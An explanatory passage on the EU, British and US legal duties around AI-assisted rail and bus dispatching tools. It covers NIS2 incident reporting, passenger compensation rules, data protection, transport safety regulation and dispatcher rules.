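The NIS2 cybersecurity directive covers railway infrastructure managers and train companies above a certain size, as well as every designated critical entity, which can include a tram or bus operator. They must manage the risks to their networks and supply chains. After a significant incident, they must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. These deadlines apply if somebody seriously disrupts the service by feeding false closures into a dispatching tool, even if no signal was touched. Software suppliers have separate duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, most of which apply from December 2027.

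**Passenger rights.** Under Regulation (EU) 2021/782, rail passengers can choose between a refund and onward travel if they can expect to arrive at least 60 minutes late. Compensation is at least 25 per cent of the fare for a delay of one to two hours and at least 50 per cent for a longer delay. If a train is blocked on the track, the train company must get passengers to a station or their destination where physically possible.

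A train company does not have to pay compensation for delays with some causes outside its control, such as extreme weather or people on the track, but it does have to pay for delays caused by the infrastructure manager's mistakes. If DB InfraGO's dispatching delays another company's train by 70 minutes, that company owes its passengers the 25 per cent compensation and has to try to recover the money. A company can therefore lose money because of a tool's bad advice, even if it did not choose the tool or see the recommendation.

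Local passengers have fewer rights. Member states may exempt urban, suburban and regional trains from much of the regulation, and most EU rights for bus passengers apply only to services of 250 kilometres or more. People who miss the last connection after a wrong short turn usually depend on national law or the operator's own guarantee. The ban on discrimination against disabled passengers applies to short bus routes too, so an operator can't excuse an inaccessible replacement service by saying that the tool planned it.

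Data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act, so an operator needs a lawful purpose for keeping call recordings and logs of the advice staff accepted, even where the AI Act requires logs. National employment law may also give works councils a say in how managers use these records.

### Great Britain and the United States

Neither Great Britain nor the United States has adopted a general law modelled on the AI Act. In both countries, the relevant duties for a dispatching tool come mainly from transport safety law, which covers paper procedures as well as neural networks.

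In Great Britain, the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 require operators to assess and control risks and to cooperate with one another on safety. They cover trams and metros as well as mainline railways, so the gap between the modes is smaller than in EU law. The Office of Rail and Road enforces them. Mainline railways still use a domestic version of Regulation 402/2013 as well. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect staff and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. A bus company would therefore have to consider the low bridge whether or not its software counts as AI.

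In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration regulates mainline and commuter railways and requires passenger railways to run a system safety programme that identifies and reduces hazards. The Federal Transit Administration requires safety plans from most urban transport agencies that receive its funding, and state bodies oversee metros and light rail. Federal law limits train dispatchers to nine hours' work in any 24 hours at offices with two or more shifts, and in 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule requiring railways to certify dispatchers.

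On American lines without signals, trains move on an authority that the dispatcher issues by radio or data link, and there may be no interlocking to block a conflicting one. The dispatching software itself often checks that two authorities do not overlap. A supplier that adds AI recommendations to this software has to keep them separate from that check, because an error that affected both could put two trains on the same track.
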